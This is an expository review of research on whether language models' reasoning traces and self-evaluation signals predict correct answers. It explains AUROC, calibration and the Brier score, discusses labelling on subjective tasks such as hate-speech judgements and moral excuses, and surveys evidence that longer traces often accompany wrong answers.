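# Can a language model's reasoning trace predict whether its answer is right? Objective and subjective tasks compared

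## Reasoning traces, self-evaluation signals and how their predictive power is measured

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They restate the problem, try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it. The text between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Properties of this trace, and of the computation that produces it, can help predict whether the answer is right. Researchers have tested such predictions mostly on mathematics, code and factual questions, where answers can be checked against an answer key. But people also ask models whether a comment is offensive or which of two essays is better, and it is less clear what counts as a right answer to those questions.

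A self-evaluation signal is any number computed from a model's own output or internal states and used to predict whether its answer is right. For example, a model might be asked how many packs of 12 pens a teacher must buy if she needs 150 pens. It might write: "150 divided by 12 is 12.5. So maybe 12 packs? No, that gives 144, six short. She needs 13." It then answers 13, which is right. The trace's length (nineteen words), its number of hedges (one, "maybe") and its number of reversals (one, "No") can each serve as a signal. So can the probability the model assigned to each token and the internal activations from which it computed those probabilities, although a reader sees neither. Signals can also come from running the model ten times, with perhaps nine runs ending in 13 and one in 12, or from asking it how sure it is, to which it may reply "95%".

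### Where the signals come from

Features of the written text are the easiest to collect because a researcher needs only the trace to count its words, hedges or changes of direction.

Token probabilities take a little more. Before each token the model computes a probability for every possible next one, given the question and everything it has written so far. If *q*ₜ is the probability it gave to the token that it then wrote at position *t*, the probability of a whole text of *T* tokens is the product

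$$q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_T.$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the text grows, so researchers often take its *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, before comparing texts of different lengths. A single average over a long trace still loses detail, because most of the tokens are routine. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) therefore scores a trace by its least probable tokens. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also uses the order of the tokens, treating uncertainty as a curve along the trace. Uncertainty fell along both correct and incorrect traces, and the two groups overlapped, but their average curves differed in places. The shape of the curve strongly predicted correctness on mathematical and logical tasks.

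Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model's layers pass to one another. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to read a property such as correctness from them. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that hidden states encode the type of an error, or that a question has no answer, before either shows in the output.

Measuring agreement among samples requires several runs on the same question. An answer's score is the share of runs that reach it, so 13 packs would score 0.9 in the example above. With free text, somebody has to decide which answers count as the same, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Repeated runs also take a lot of compute when traces are long. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduces the compute by restarting the model partway through a trace and sampling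 ten short continuations of about 200 tokens each.

A self-report is a model's rating, in words or numbers, of its own confidence, effort or ability. The model writes it when asked, as text separate from the reasoning trace. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including confidence, effort, ability and how pleasant the task was. Their results are only indirect evidence about reasoning traces, because a model's effort rating may not match the amount of work in its trace.

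Some methods combine signals from different families. *TrAC* (2026) gives a finished trace back to the model, checks whether the model gives the same answer again, and combines the result with token-level uncertainty from the original run. Across five benchmarks and three model families, this single-trace signal outperformed agreement among eight samples. The comparison is a little uneven because *TrAC* learns from answers already marked right or wrong, while a plain vote share uses no such labels.

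The families differ a good deal in what they demand of whoever wants to use them:

| Signal | Access needed | Cost beyond one ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the written text | The trace itself | None |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | None |
| Hidden states | The model's weights | Very little per answer, once a probe exists |
| Agreement among samples | Final answers only | A full run for every extra sample |
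| Self-report | Ordinary text output | A short extra reply |

Limited access restricts what outsiders can measure on the leading closed models. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation on reasoning in Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models they receive it only if they request it. A count of hedges in such a summary would partly reflect how the summarising model writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, but its interface also returns the exact number of reasoning tokens, so outsiders can still measure the trace's length. Token probabilities are less consistently available. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message refusing them for reasoning models, but added that GPT-5.1 did return some. Outsiders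 can still sample a closed model repeatedly or ask it for a self-report, but they need a model with public weights to study hidden states.

### What people want the signals for

Confidence signals can help choose among sampled answers. The standard method, running the model many times and taking the most common answer, works but wastes a lot of computation. In *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), majority voting raised the accuracy of the small open model Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, but it took 511 extra traces per question. The paper's own method drops traces with low token-level confidence, either after the model has finished them, so that they don't get an equal vote, or while it is still writing, which also saves computation.

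A system can also use a signal to decide when to decline to answer, or when to pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral and a right answer does no harm. The system should then answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The rule changes if the person can also be wrong, and Lin and colleagues note that methods for learning when to defer account for the expert's error rate.

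Choosing among samples only requires scores that correctly rank answers to the same question. A test that pools many questions does not directly measure this. The 90% rule, however, requires scores that work as probabilities.

### Does the signal rank right answers above wrong ones?

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half. If *s*⁺ is the score of the right answer and *s*⁻ that of the wrong one,

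$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-}).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model answers six questions. Its three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its three wrong answers score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

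AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. This makes it convenient for raw signals such as trace length, which aren't probabilities. When shorter traces go with right answers, negative length can be used as the score. But even if AUROC is high, a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the answer is right.

### Do the scores match real success rates?

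A signal is calibrated if, among all answers that score *p*, a fraction *p* are right. The most common summary of how far a signal falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by score, takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

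If the example's scores are split into two bins at 0.5, the upper bin holds 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Their average is 0.75, and three of the four answers are right, so there is no gap between average score and accuracy. The lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.3, and both answers are wrong, so the gap is 0.35. Weighting the gaps by bin size gives an ECE of about 0.12. Halving the scores puts all six answers in the lower bin, with an average score of 0.31 and an accuracy of 0.5, and ECE rises to 0.19.

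ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, each of the original six answers falls in its own bin, and ECE rises from 0.12 to 0.35 even though no score has changed. Six answers is a very small sample, but Lin and colleagues report that the choice of bins can also change which method comes out ahead on real data.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared distance between the score *c* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

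$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The six answers give 0.158, and halving the scores worsens this to 0.223.

If a model is right 70% of the time and a signal gives every answer a score of 0.7, the signal is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. It is also useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this case in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration alone is a poor standard. They add that a signal's calibration depends on the set of questions. If half the questions are arithmetic, with 90% of answers right, and the other half are harder, with 50% right, a constant score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on the full set but off by 0.2 on each half. Anyone comparing two kinds of task should therefore compute calibration separately for each.

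A split of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, shows what the constant lacks. Group the answers by score, so that group *k* has *n*ₖ answers with score *c*ₖ, of which a share *a*ₖ are right, and let *ā* be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base-rate term}}.$$

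Resolution measures how much actual accuracy differs between the groups, and the base-rate term is the same for every signal on the same answers. If a model is right half the time, a constant score of 0.5 has no calibration error and no resolution, and its Brier score is 0.25. A better signal scores half the answers 0.8 and the other half 0.2, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are right. It also has no calibration error, but its resolution of 0.09 lowers its Brier score to 0.16. Its AUROC is 0.80.

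When Bhattacharyya and colleagues applied Murphy's split to models' self-reports, ratings of pleasantness came close to a constant prediction. Their calibration error was fairly low because the values clustered near the mean, but they predicted failure poorly. Confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but a much larger calibration error, largely because the models were too optimistic.

Matta and colleagues compared three signals from one open reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked to verify its answer had 0.60, and agreement among sixteen samples had 0.83. Agreement also had the lowest calibration error, at 0.25 against 0.78 and 0.70 for the other two (on a variant of ECE that squares the gaps), but 0.25 is still too large to treat the scores as probabilities. This ranking may not hold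 for long mathematical traces, because the questions tested factual recall.

### Accuracy on the answers a system keeps

Selective accuracy is the share of right answers among those a system gives. It means little without coverage, the share of questions the system answers. In the six-answer example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps four answers, three of them right, so selective accuracy is 75% at a coverage of two thirds. A threshold of 0.75 keeps two answers, both right. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold. Halving every score would not change this curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, but a system with its threshold fixed at 0.5 would then answer nothing.

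The gains with real models are uneven. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave models hard questions and let them abstain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 28% when it had to answer everything and 32% when it could abstain. When the prompt also told it to consider its confidence, effort and ability first, it scored 42% on the questions it chose to answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash rose only from 52% to 53%. Its ratings before answering gave some indication of which questions it would get wrong, but it did not act on them.

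### The label

All these measures use a score for each answer and a label that marks the answer as right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that most benchmarks already supply the label, through an exact match with a reference answer, a set of software tests or a verified final result, so developers could already report calibration. But the two researchers found no calibration results in the public documents for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The evidence on how well these signals work therefore comes mostly from separate studies, each with its own models, questions and labels.

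A vote share or token probability can be computed without an answer key, which is needed only to test how well the signal predicts correctness. Probes and *TrAC* also need labelled answers for training, so a doubtful key affects both the signal and the test.

Changing one label can substantially change both AUROC and ECE. If a second marker accepts the answer that scored 0.7, which the first marker rejected, every right answer among the six outranks every wrong one. AUROC rises from 0.89 to 1, while ECE, on the same two bins, worsens from 0.12 to 0.28. If the second marker instead rejects the answer that scored 0.9, AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.63. The model, its traces and its scores are identical in all three cases. In the pens example, arithmetic shows which marker is mistaken, but when people disagree about whether a comment is offensive, both markers may be reporting their honest judgement.

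## What counts as a right answer in objective and subjective tasks

The pens question is an objective task because markers can check answers against a key that does not depend on who does the checking. A task is subjective when what counts as right depends on people's judgement, preferences or values, as with the offensive comment.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turned this distinction into working criteria so that three language models could sort the study's tasks. Under these criteria, a task is objective if an answer key could exist and two independent evaluators would always accept the same correct answer. It can still have a small set of right answers or allow trivial differences in phrasing and rounding. A task is subjective if reasonable, well-informed people could disagree about the best answer without any of them being factually wrong, or if its answer key records a consensus of annotators.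 Without the rule about consensus, almost any benchmark would count as objective, since its developers could create a key by polling people.

The criteria still leave room for dispute. The three models' agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was only 0.54. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, *p*ₒ, with the rate expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two raters who agree on 65% of yes-or-no items, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.3. By majority vote, the models classed 33 tasks as objective and 12 as subjective. This list is somewhat longer than the 38 tasks in the main analysis. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the models classed matching a Swedish proverb to a German one with the same meaning as objective, but choosing the moral of a fable as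 subjective.

### Five ways to mark the same answer

Suppose someone comments under a local news story, "I wish the refugees would settle in some other town." Three of five annotators label the comment hateful and two label it not hateful. Whether a model that answers "hateful" is right depends on what the researcher chooses to compare its answer with.

A right answer can be defined as one that matches the author's key, set by whoever wrote the item or the labelling rules. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a single belief spelled out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, so the dataset is a survey of their beliefs. Under prescriptive guidelines that reserve "hateful" for insults and threats, the model and three of the annotators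 are wrong about the refugee comment.

The target is usually the majority label, the answer chosen by the most annotators. According to *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026), it is conventionally the only training target in detecting sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. By this standard the model is right. But the majority label omits the two dissenting votes, and *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and tested on such labels may simply reproduce the majority's perspective. A different panel could also reverse a 3–2 majority. If 60% of the population would call the comment hateful, a new panel of five would still reach the opposite verdict about 32% of the time.

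A soft label keeps the whole split, here 60% hateful and 40% not. One way to score against it is to add up the overlap between the model's probabilities *p* and the human shares *h* over all the possible answers *k*:

$$\text{overlap}=\sum_k \min(p_k,h_k).$$

A model that simply answers "hateful" puts all its probability on one label and scores 0.6, so it is partly right. If it had given "hateful" a probability of 0.7, it would have scored 0.9. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that measures of this kind test whether a model's distribution matches people's, not whether its decisions are good. The difference matters in moderation, because a moderator has to either delete the comment or leave it up.

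Soft labels also depend on who does the labelling. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines 15 items that appear in four datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In pairwise comparisons of the datasets, the label shares were identical only 2.2% of the time, though the labels ranked in the same order 43.3% of the time. The first figure exaggerates the instability, because one dataset had four annotators per item and another had five, so their shares could match only when all annotators in both chose the same label. This difference in annotator numbers is less likely to explain why the rankings differed in more than half of the comparisons.

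Since AUROC needs each answer marked right or wrong, a researcher with soft labels must set a cut-off, or count the model's answer as right for three people and wrong for two, in which case disagreement limits the AUROC that any signal can reach. (*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) deals with the corresponding limit on accuracy.)

The target can also be one particular person's judgement. The model is then right if that person is among the three and wrong if she is among the two. This only makes sense if individuals judge consistently. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using four annotators who had explained their labels in writing. A classifier that saw one label and explanation identified the annotator 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With the average of 50 annotations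 by the same person, it reached 96%. Some of that consistency probably comes from writing style, since the annotators also differed in habits such as explanation length.

The last target is a pairwise preference, where raters see two replies and choose the better one. Suppose the model's reply is compared with one that says "not hateful" and gives a careful explanation. If one of the three annotators who found the comment hateful prefers that explanation, the model loses 3–2, even though nobody has changed their mind about the comment. A rejected reply is not necessarily wrong. In the preference pairs that Chen, Hong and colleagues used for training, both responses were valid, and the rejected one was just less typical of the annotator the model was learning to imitate.

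| Target | What it holds for the refugee comment | Verdict on "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Author's key | Not hateful: neither an insult nor a threat | Wrong |
| Majority label | Hateful | Right |
| Soft label | 60% hateful, 40% not | Partly right (0.6) |
| One person's judgement | Hateful for three annotators, not for two | Depends on the person |
| Pairwise preference | Three of five prefer the rival reply | Loses |

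The choice of target also changes what a confidence score means. Suppose again that 60% of a large population finds the comment hateful, and that the model answers "hateful" with 60% confidence. That confidence is exactly right if the target is the judgement of a person drawn at random, but too low if the target is the population's majority view, which is "hateful".

### Other reasons why people disagree

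Researchers use the term human label variation for plausible differences among annotators, rather than mistakes. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) stress that the disagreement in a dataset usually includes both such differences and errors. They also point out that people reason in a circle when they take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then treat the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective.

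Low agreement is common on tasks that most people would call subjective. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites kappas of 0.27 for the emotion dataset GoEmotions and 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain. But Gruber and colleagues also list disagreement in supposedly objective tasks, including labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. What it would take to resolve a disagreement is a better guide to whether a task is subjective than how much disagreement there is.

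Better evidence or more careful work resolves a question that is merely difficult. Two students may disagree about whether 2,047 is prime until one finds that it is 23 times 89. Perception can be difficult in the same way. An untidy handwritten digit may be hard to read, but the right answer is the digit its writer meant. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports new labels for images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Annotators disagreed on about 40% of the images, but the majority label differed from the original on only about 3%.

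Ambiguous wording needs clarification. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk, and the writer could say which. Gruber and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity by looking at individual annotators as well as the group. Annotators may each answer a purely subjective item the same way every time while disagreeing with one another, whereas even a single annotator may waver on an ambiguous item. *Rethinking Ground Truth* uses "ambiguity" more broadly, to include phrases that are acceptable in some communities and offensive in others. The writer can explain what an unclear pronoun refers to, but an explanation would not remove these differences between communities.

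Some questions have several right answers. Asked to name a river that flows through at least two countries, one person may say the Rhine and another the Mekong, and an atlas confirms that both are right. The list of such rivers is rather long for the "small, enumerable set" in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' criteria, but the task is objective because the list exists and does not depend on anyone's values. An answer key that accepted only the Rhine would be wrong. Questions like this are also useful for experiments on how variety among answers affects a signal, because their answers vary for reasons other than people's values.

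Finally, annotators get tired or click the wrong button. Asking the same person again will often expose this kind of error.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put several of these causes into one statistical framework. Its central idea is to separate what annotators believe from how reliably they express it. The label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

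$$Y_{ijt}\sim f(\mu_j+\delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt}).$$

The first term is the belief, which consists of the shared reading of the item (*μ*ⱼ) and this annotator's stable departure from it (*δ*ᵢⱼ). The other terms affect how the belief turns into a label. They represent how hard or ambiguous the item is for everybody (*β*ⱼ) and the annotator's general tendencies (*ρ*ᵢ) and passing lapses (*σ*ᵢⱼₜ).

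The paper illustrates the terms with remarks that two people label as offensive or not. One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does, which is a difference in belief. Both waver over "Oh, that's just perfect" because its meaning depends on the context. Both think sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss." One of them once mislabels "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", against their own standard. A vote count would show a split in both the first and third cases, though only the first is a difference in values.

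To separate the terms with real data, researchers have to ask people more than once. Chew and colleagues used a natural language inference dataset of 500 items. Four annotators had labeled the items and explained their labels, and two months later they judged everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The researchers first counted any departure from the consensus as an error. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, although the researchers had identified those items partly from the labels themselves. They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. Under this definition, the differences between items almost vanished, while the differences between annotators were large. Annotators mostly stood by their own readings of unclear sentences, and ambiguity slightly reduced the odds of an error.

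The evidence is mixed for Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual truths fit this dataset better than a single shared truth. When they modelled who accepted whose labels, items accounted for about four times as much variance as the pairing of particular annotators. The largest component, differences between judges, may just reflect how strict each judge was. The researchers also note that two annotators can agree consistently because they share a shortcut or the same training. With only four annotators, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

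### Fables, excuses and poems

Choosing the moral of a fable takes judgement, but people agree on it fairly well. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a multiple-choice test built from 709 fables and short stories. In one, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her that getting her head back is reward enough. The right answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked" because it is the moral attached to the original text. In a trial on 20 fables, some of them deliberately ambiguous, five annotators agreed with kappas of 0.6 to 0.75.

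Some of this agreement comes from the format. The researchers designed the other four options to be plausible but wrong, and replaced at least one option in 152 of the fables after human checks. They also rewrote morals that reflected outdated values, so the answer key for those fables no longer gives the original author's moral. When models wrote morals in their own words, human evaluation suggested that the task may have no single right answer. The same story can therefore make a more subjective task when the reader writes a moral than when they pick one from a list.

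Judging excuses looks more objective than it is because ETHICS, a well-known benchmark of moral scenarios, supplies an answer key. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the benchmark. In one item, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues quote, someone who should be studying for an exam explains that they aren't because they heard it is really hard. Few people would accept that excuse. The benchmark's developers removed scenarios on which annotators' agreement was low, which makes the key cleaner but leaves the excuses people argue about under-represented. A signal that predicts correctness well on ETHICS might do worse on those excuses.

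People who agree on a verdict may disagree on the reason for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reuses ETHICS scenarios and asks annotators for their reasons as well as their verdicts. For an excuse, they say whether the main consideration is that the duty was impossible to fulfil, that the excuse is irrelevant, or that it is morally right or wrong. One person may reject the exam excuse because difficulty is irrelevant to the duty to study, and another because shirking is wrong. If the answer key records only verdicts, these two people count as agreeing completely.

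Judging a poem is closer to the subjective end, though parts of it are objective. Anyone can check whether a sonnet has fourteen lines, and a reader who dislikes a poem because he misread a word has made a mistake others can point out. Two careful readers may still disagree about which of two poems is better after correcting every such mistake. A competition can choose a winner by publishing criteria and appointing a jury. A model can then be right or wrong about which poem the jury will pick, though a different jury might well pick the other one.

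Objective and subjective tasks differ in degree. Precise guidelines, a short list of options or the removal of disputed items can make a task easier to mark consistently. But the choice of guidelines, options and annotators can change the answer key. On a subjective task, "correct" usually means "in agreement with some group", so anyone claiming that a signal predicts correctness needs to specify the group.

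### What if moral questions have true answers?

Moral realists would object to treating moral questions this way, because they hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, whether an excuse is reasonable may be a difficult question rather than a matter of opinion. Majorities have been wrong before, as they were about slavery, so a model that disagreed with all five annotators could be correct.

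Disagreement doesn't settle whether moral questions have right answers. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a course of action would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92), but much less on what should be done (kappa 0.32 to 0.36), even though they had the consequences in front of them. An anti-realist can say that once people agree on the facts, only their values are left to differ, while a realist can reply that weighing the consequences correctly is the hard part and that people often get it wrong.

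If moral realism is true, a majority label on a moral question is fallible evidence about the right answer, and a soft label shows how opinion is divided even though there is a right answer. The minority might be mistaken, or might be the only ones who are right. This would not automatically apply to judging poems or jokes, since someone can be a realist about morality but not about taste.

The tests would stay as they are. Mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof even when nobody knows the answer to a problem. Moral questions have no comparable procedure, so researchers would still have to build their answer keys from human judgements. An AUROC computed with those keys would still measure how well a signal predicts agreement with the people who supplied the judgements. If a model were right where the majority was wrong, and its confidence signal gave those answers high scores,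 the test would count each of them against the signal.

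## Signals in the written text of the trace

Nearly all the evidence on the written trace comes from objective tasks. Length is the simplest feature to measure, and traces that lead to wrong answers are often long. In the pens example, the model tried 12 packs before it reached 13. If a model has no clear way to solve a harder problem, it may make many such attempts and recheck each one, which lengthens the trace. It is also more likely to get such a problem wrong.

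Models make more errors on questions that they answer with long traces, but the length need not cause those errors. Forcing a model to reason for longer can make it more accurate. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, compare long traces to strong medicine, which hospitals give to the sickest patients. Those patients may do worse than others even if the medicine helps them.

Traces can be long for reasons other than struggle. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models repeat themselves and sometimes keep exploring alternatives after reaching the right answer. Some traces with right answers are therefore long too, which makes length a weaker signal.

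### How well length predicts correctness

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, gave three open reasoning models 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering olympiad mathematics, graduate-level knowledge, general academic subjects and trivia. Depending on the benchmark, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. These ratios pool the three models, so a model that wrote more and made more mistakes than the others could have raised them even if length did not predict its own errors. When each model was measured separately, length had an average AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70, which means that in about seven out of ten pairs of one wrong and one right trace, the wrong trace was longer.

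Length predicts correctness much better on some mathematics benchmarks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) sampled eight answers per question from eight open models on five benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the AUROC of length was between 0.838 and 0.929. On the other four benchmarks it was lower for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. This drop mainly shows that length is less informative on those benchmarks. Althoubi treats it as a failure to transfer, because the study fitted its signals on MATH-500, but ranking answers by length requires no fitting beyond deciding that shorter is better.

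The format of the questions seems to matter a great deal. Two of the other four benchmarks are mathematics competitions and two are multiple-choice tests. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Some of this gap could come from lucky guesses, since nothing in a trace need distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a model has accuracy *a* and a guess succeeds with probability *c*, Althoubi estimates the share of answers it knows, *K*, and the highest AUROC that any signal could then reach:

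$$K=\frac{a-c}{1-c},\qquad \text{ceiling}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

A model that gets 60% right on a four-option test solves about 47% of the questions and guesses on the rest. Even a signal that perfectly separated solved questions from guesses would have an AUROC of only 0.89, because some guesses are right. With ten options, as on one of the two tests, the maximum is higher. The AUROC of trace length is well below both maximums, so guessing cannot explain the whole gap.

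### The role of reasoning training

Devic, Peale and colleagues argue in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has been trained to reason. They compared Qwen2.5 models with reasoning models built from them on ten benchmarks, mostly of factual and multiple-choice questions. According to Althoubi's summary, the AUROC of length was 0.56 to 0.60 for the original models and 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models. Length was about as informative as the models' stated confidence, and the two were only loosely correlated. Adding the two, after putting them on the same scale, gave the best result in 110 of 120 comparisons.

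One simpler explanation that Devic and colleagues checked is that hard questions need longer answers and also produce more errors. On 10,000 mathematics questions, length still predicted correctness better than chance among questions of similar difficulty. This check is fairly rough, because another language model, GPT-4o, rated the difficulty, and questions at the same level could still differ in how hard they were for the model being tested.

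The other explanation is a side effect of GRPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning. GRPO scores each answer by comparing its reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question, then divides the score by the answer's length. A wrong answer with a score of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token if it has 1,000. This could train a model to write more when it is going to be wrong. To test this, Devic and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with a variant without the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the signal does not depend on the division. But both increases were small, and two sets of open-ended factual questions account for about two thirds of the variant's gain.

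Althoubi disputes that reasoning training is needed. On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 for four models that reasoned before answering and 0.878 for four that did not. But two of the latter four were Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. Switching it off doesn't change the weights, so these models had still been through reasoning training. Only the other two, both from Google's Gemma 3 family, are evidence on whether the training is needed. The larger Gemma model had the highest AUROC of all eight, at 0.929. If Gemma 3 has had no reasoning training, as Althoubi states, length can be a strong signal without it, at least in mathematics.

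Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format, arguing that answers to the questions Devic and colleagues used vary little in length. But format alone cannot explain Devic and colleagues' result, because they used the same questions before and after training. Length may be informative whenever a model writes more on questions it finds harder, which would explain both sets of results. Most models may do this on competition mathematics. On a trivia question, a model without reasoning training may write one line whether or not it knows the answer, and reasoning training may make its answers vary in length.

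### Differences between models and tasks

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, took 450 traces from each of four reasoning models on MATH-500 problems and sorted them by length into ten equal groups. Accuracy in some of those groups was as follows:

| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Second-longest tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% | 62% | 44% |
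| R1-Distill-7B | 84% | 91% | 51% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% | 69% | 84% |

Accuracy drops steeply as traces get longer for DeepSeek-R1 and for R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Zhai and colleagues call the relationship between length and accuracy "essentially flat" for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, but their figures show a decline there too. That model's accuracy was 97% in the shortest fifth of traces and between 69% and 78% in the fourth to ninth groups by length, then rose again in the longest group. Each group has only 45 traces, so differences of a few points mean little.

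The contrast may be exaggerated by a limit on trace length, which the researchers report as 8,192 tokens. The longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 4,500 words, which could come close to the cap in text full of formulas, and a model that hits the cap may never reach an answer. The longest Qwen3 traces averaged about 8,900 words, so the same cap almost certainly did not apply to them.

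Zellinger and Thomson tested whether a model makes fewer errors when the questions with the longest traces are handed to a person, using 500 of the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark. With 7.5% of questions handed over, Qwen3-235B's error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to 1%. With 20% handed over, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, although it was somewhat less accurate on its longest traces. They speculate that OpenAI had optimised o3's reasoning in ways that weaken the link between trace length and accuracy. It is hard to tell from this test whether the link is weaker in o3, because each of the three models made only about 14 to 29 errors.

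The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence on two sets of graduate-level questions, GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1. But *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports a task where most models did slightly better with longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.50 on the quarter of texts where its traces were shortest and 0.58 on the quarter where they were longest. F1 is higher when a model finds more of the true causal relations in a text and reports fewer false ones. A longer trace on this task may sometimes just be a more thorough search.

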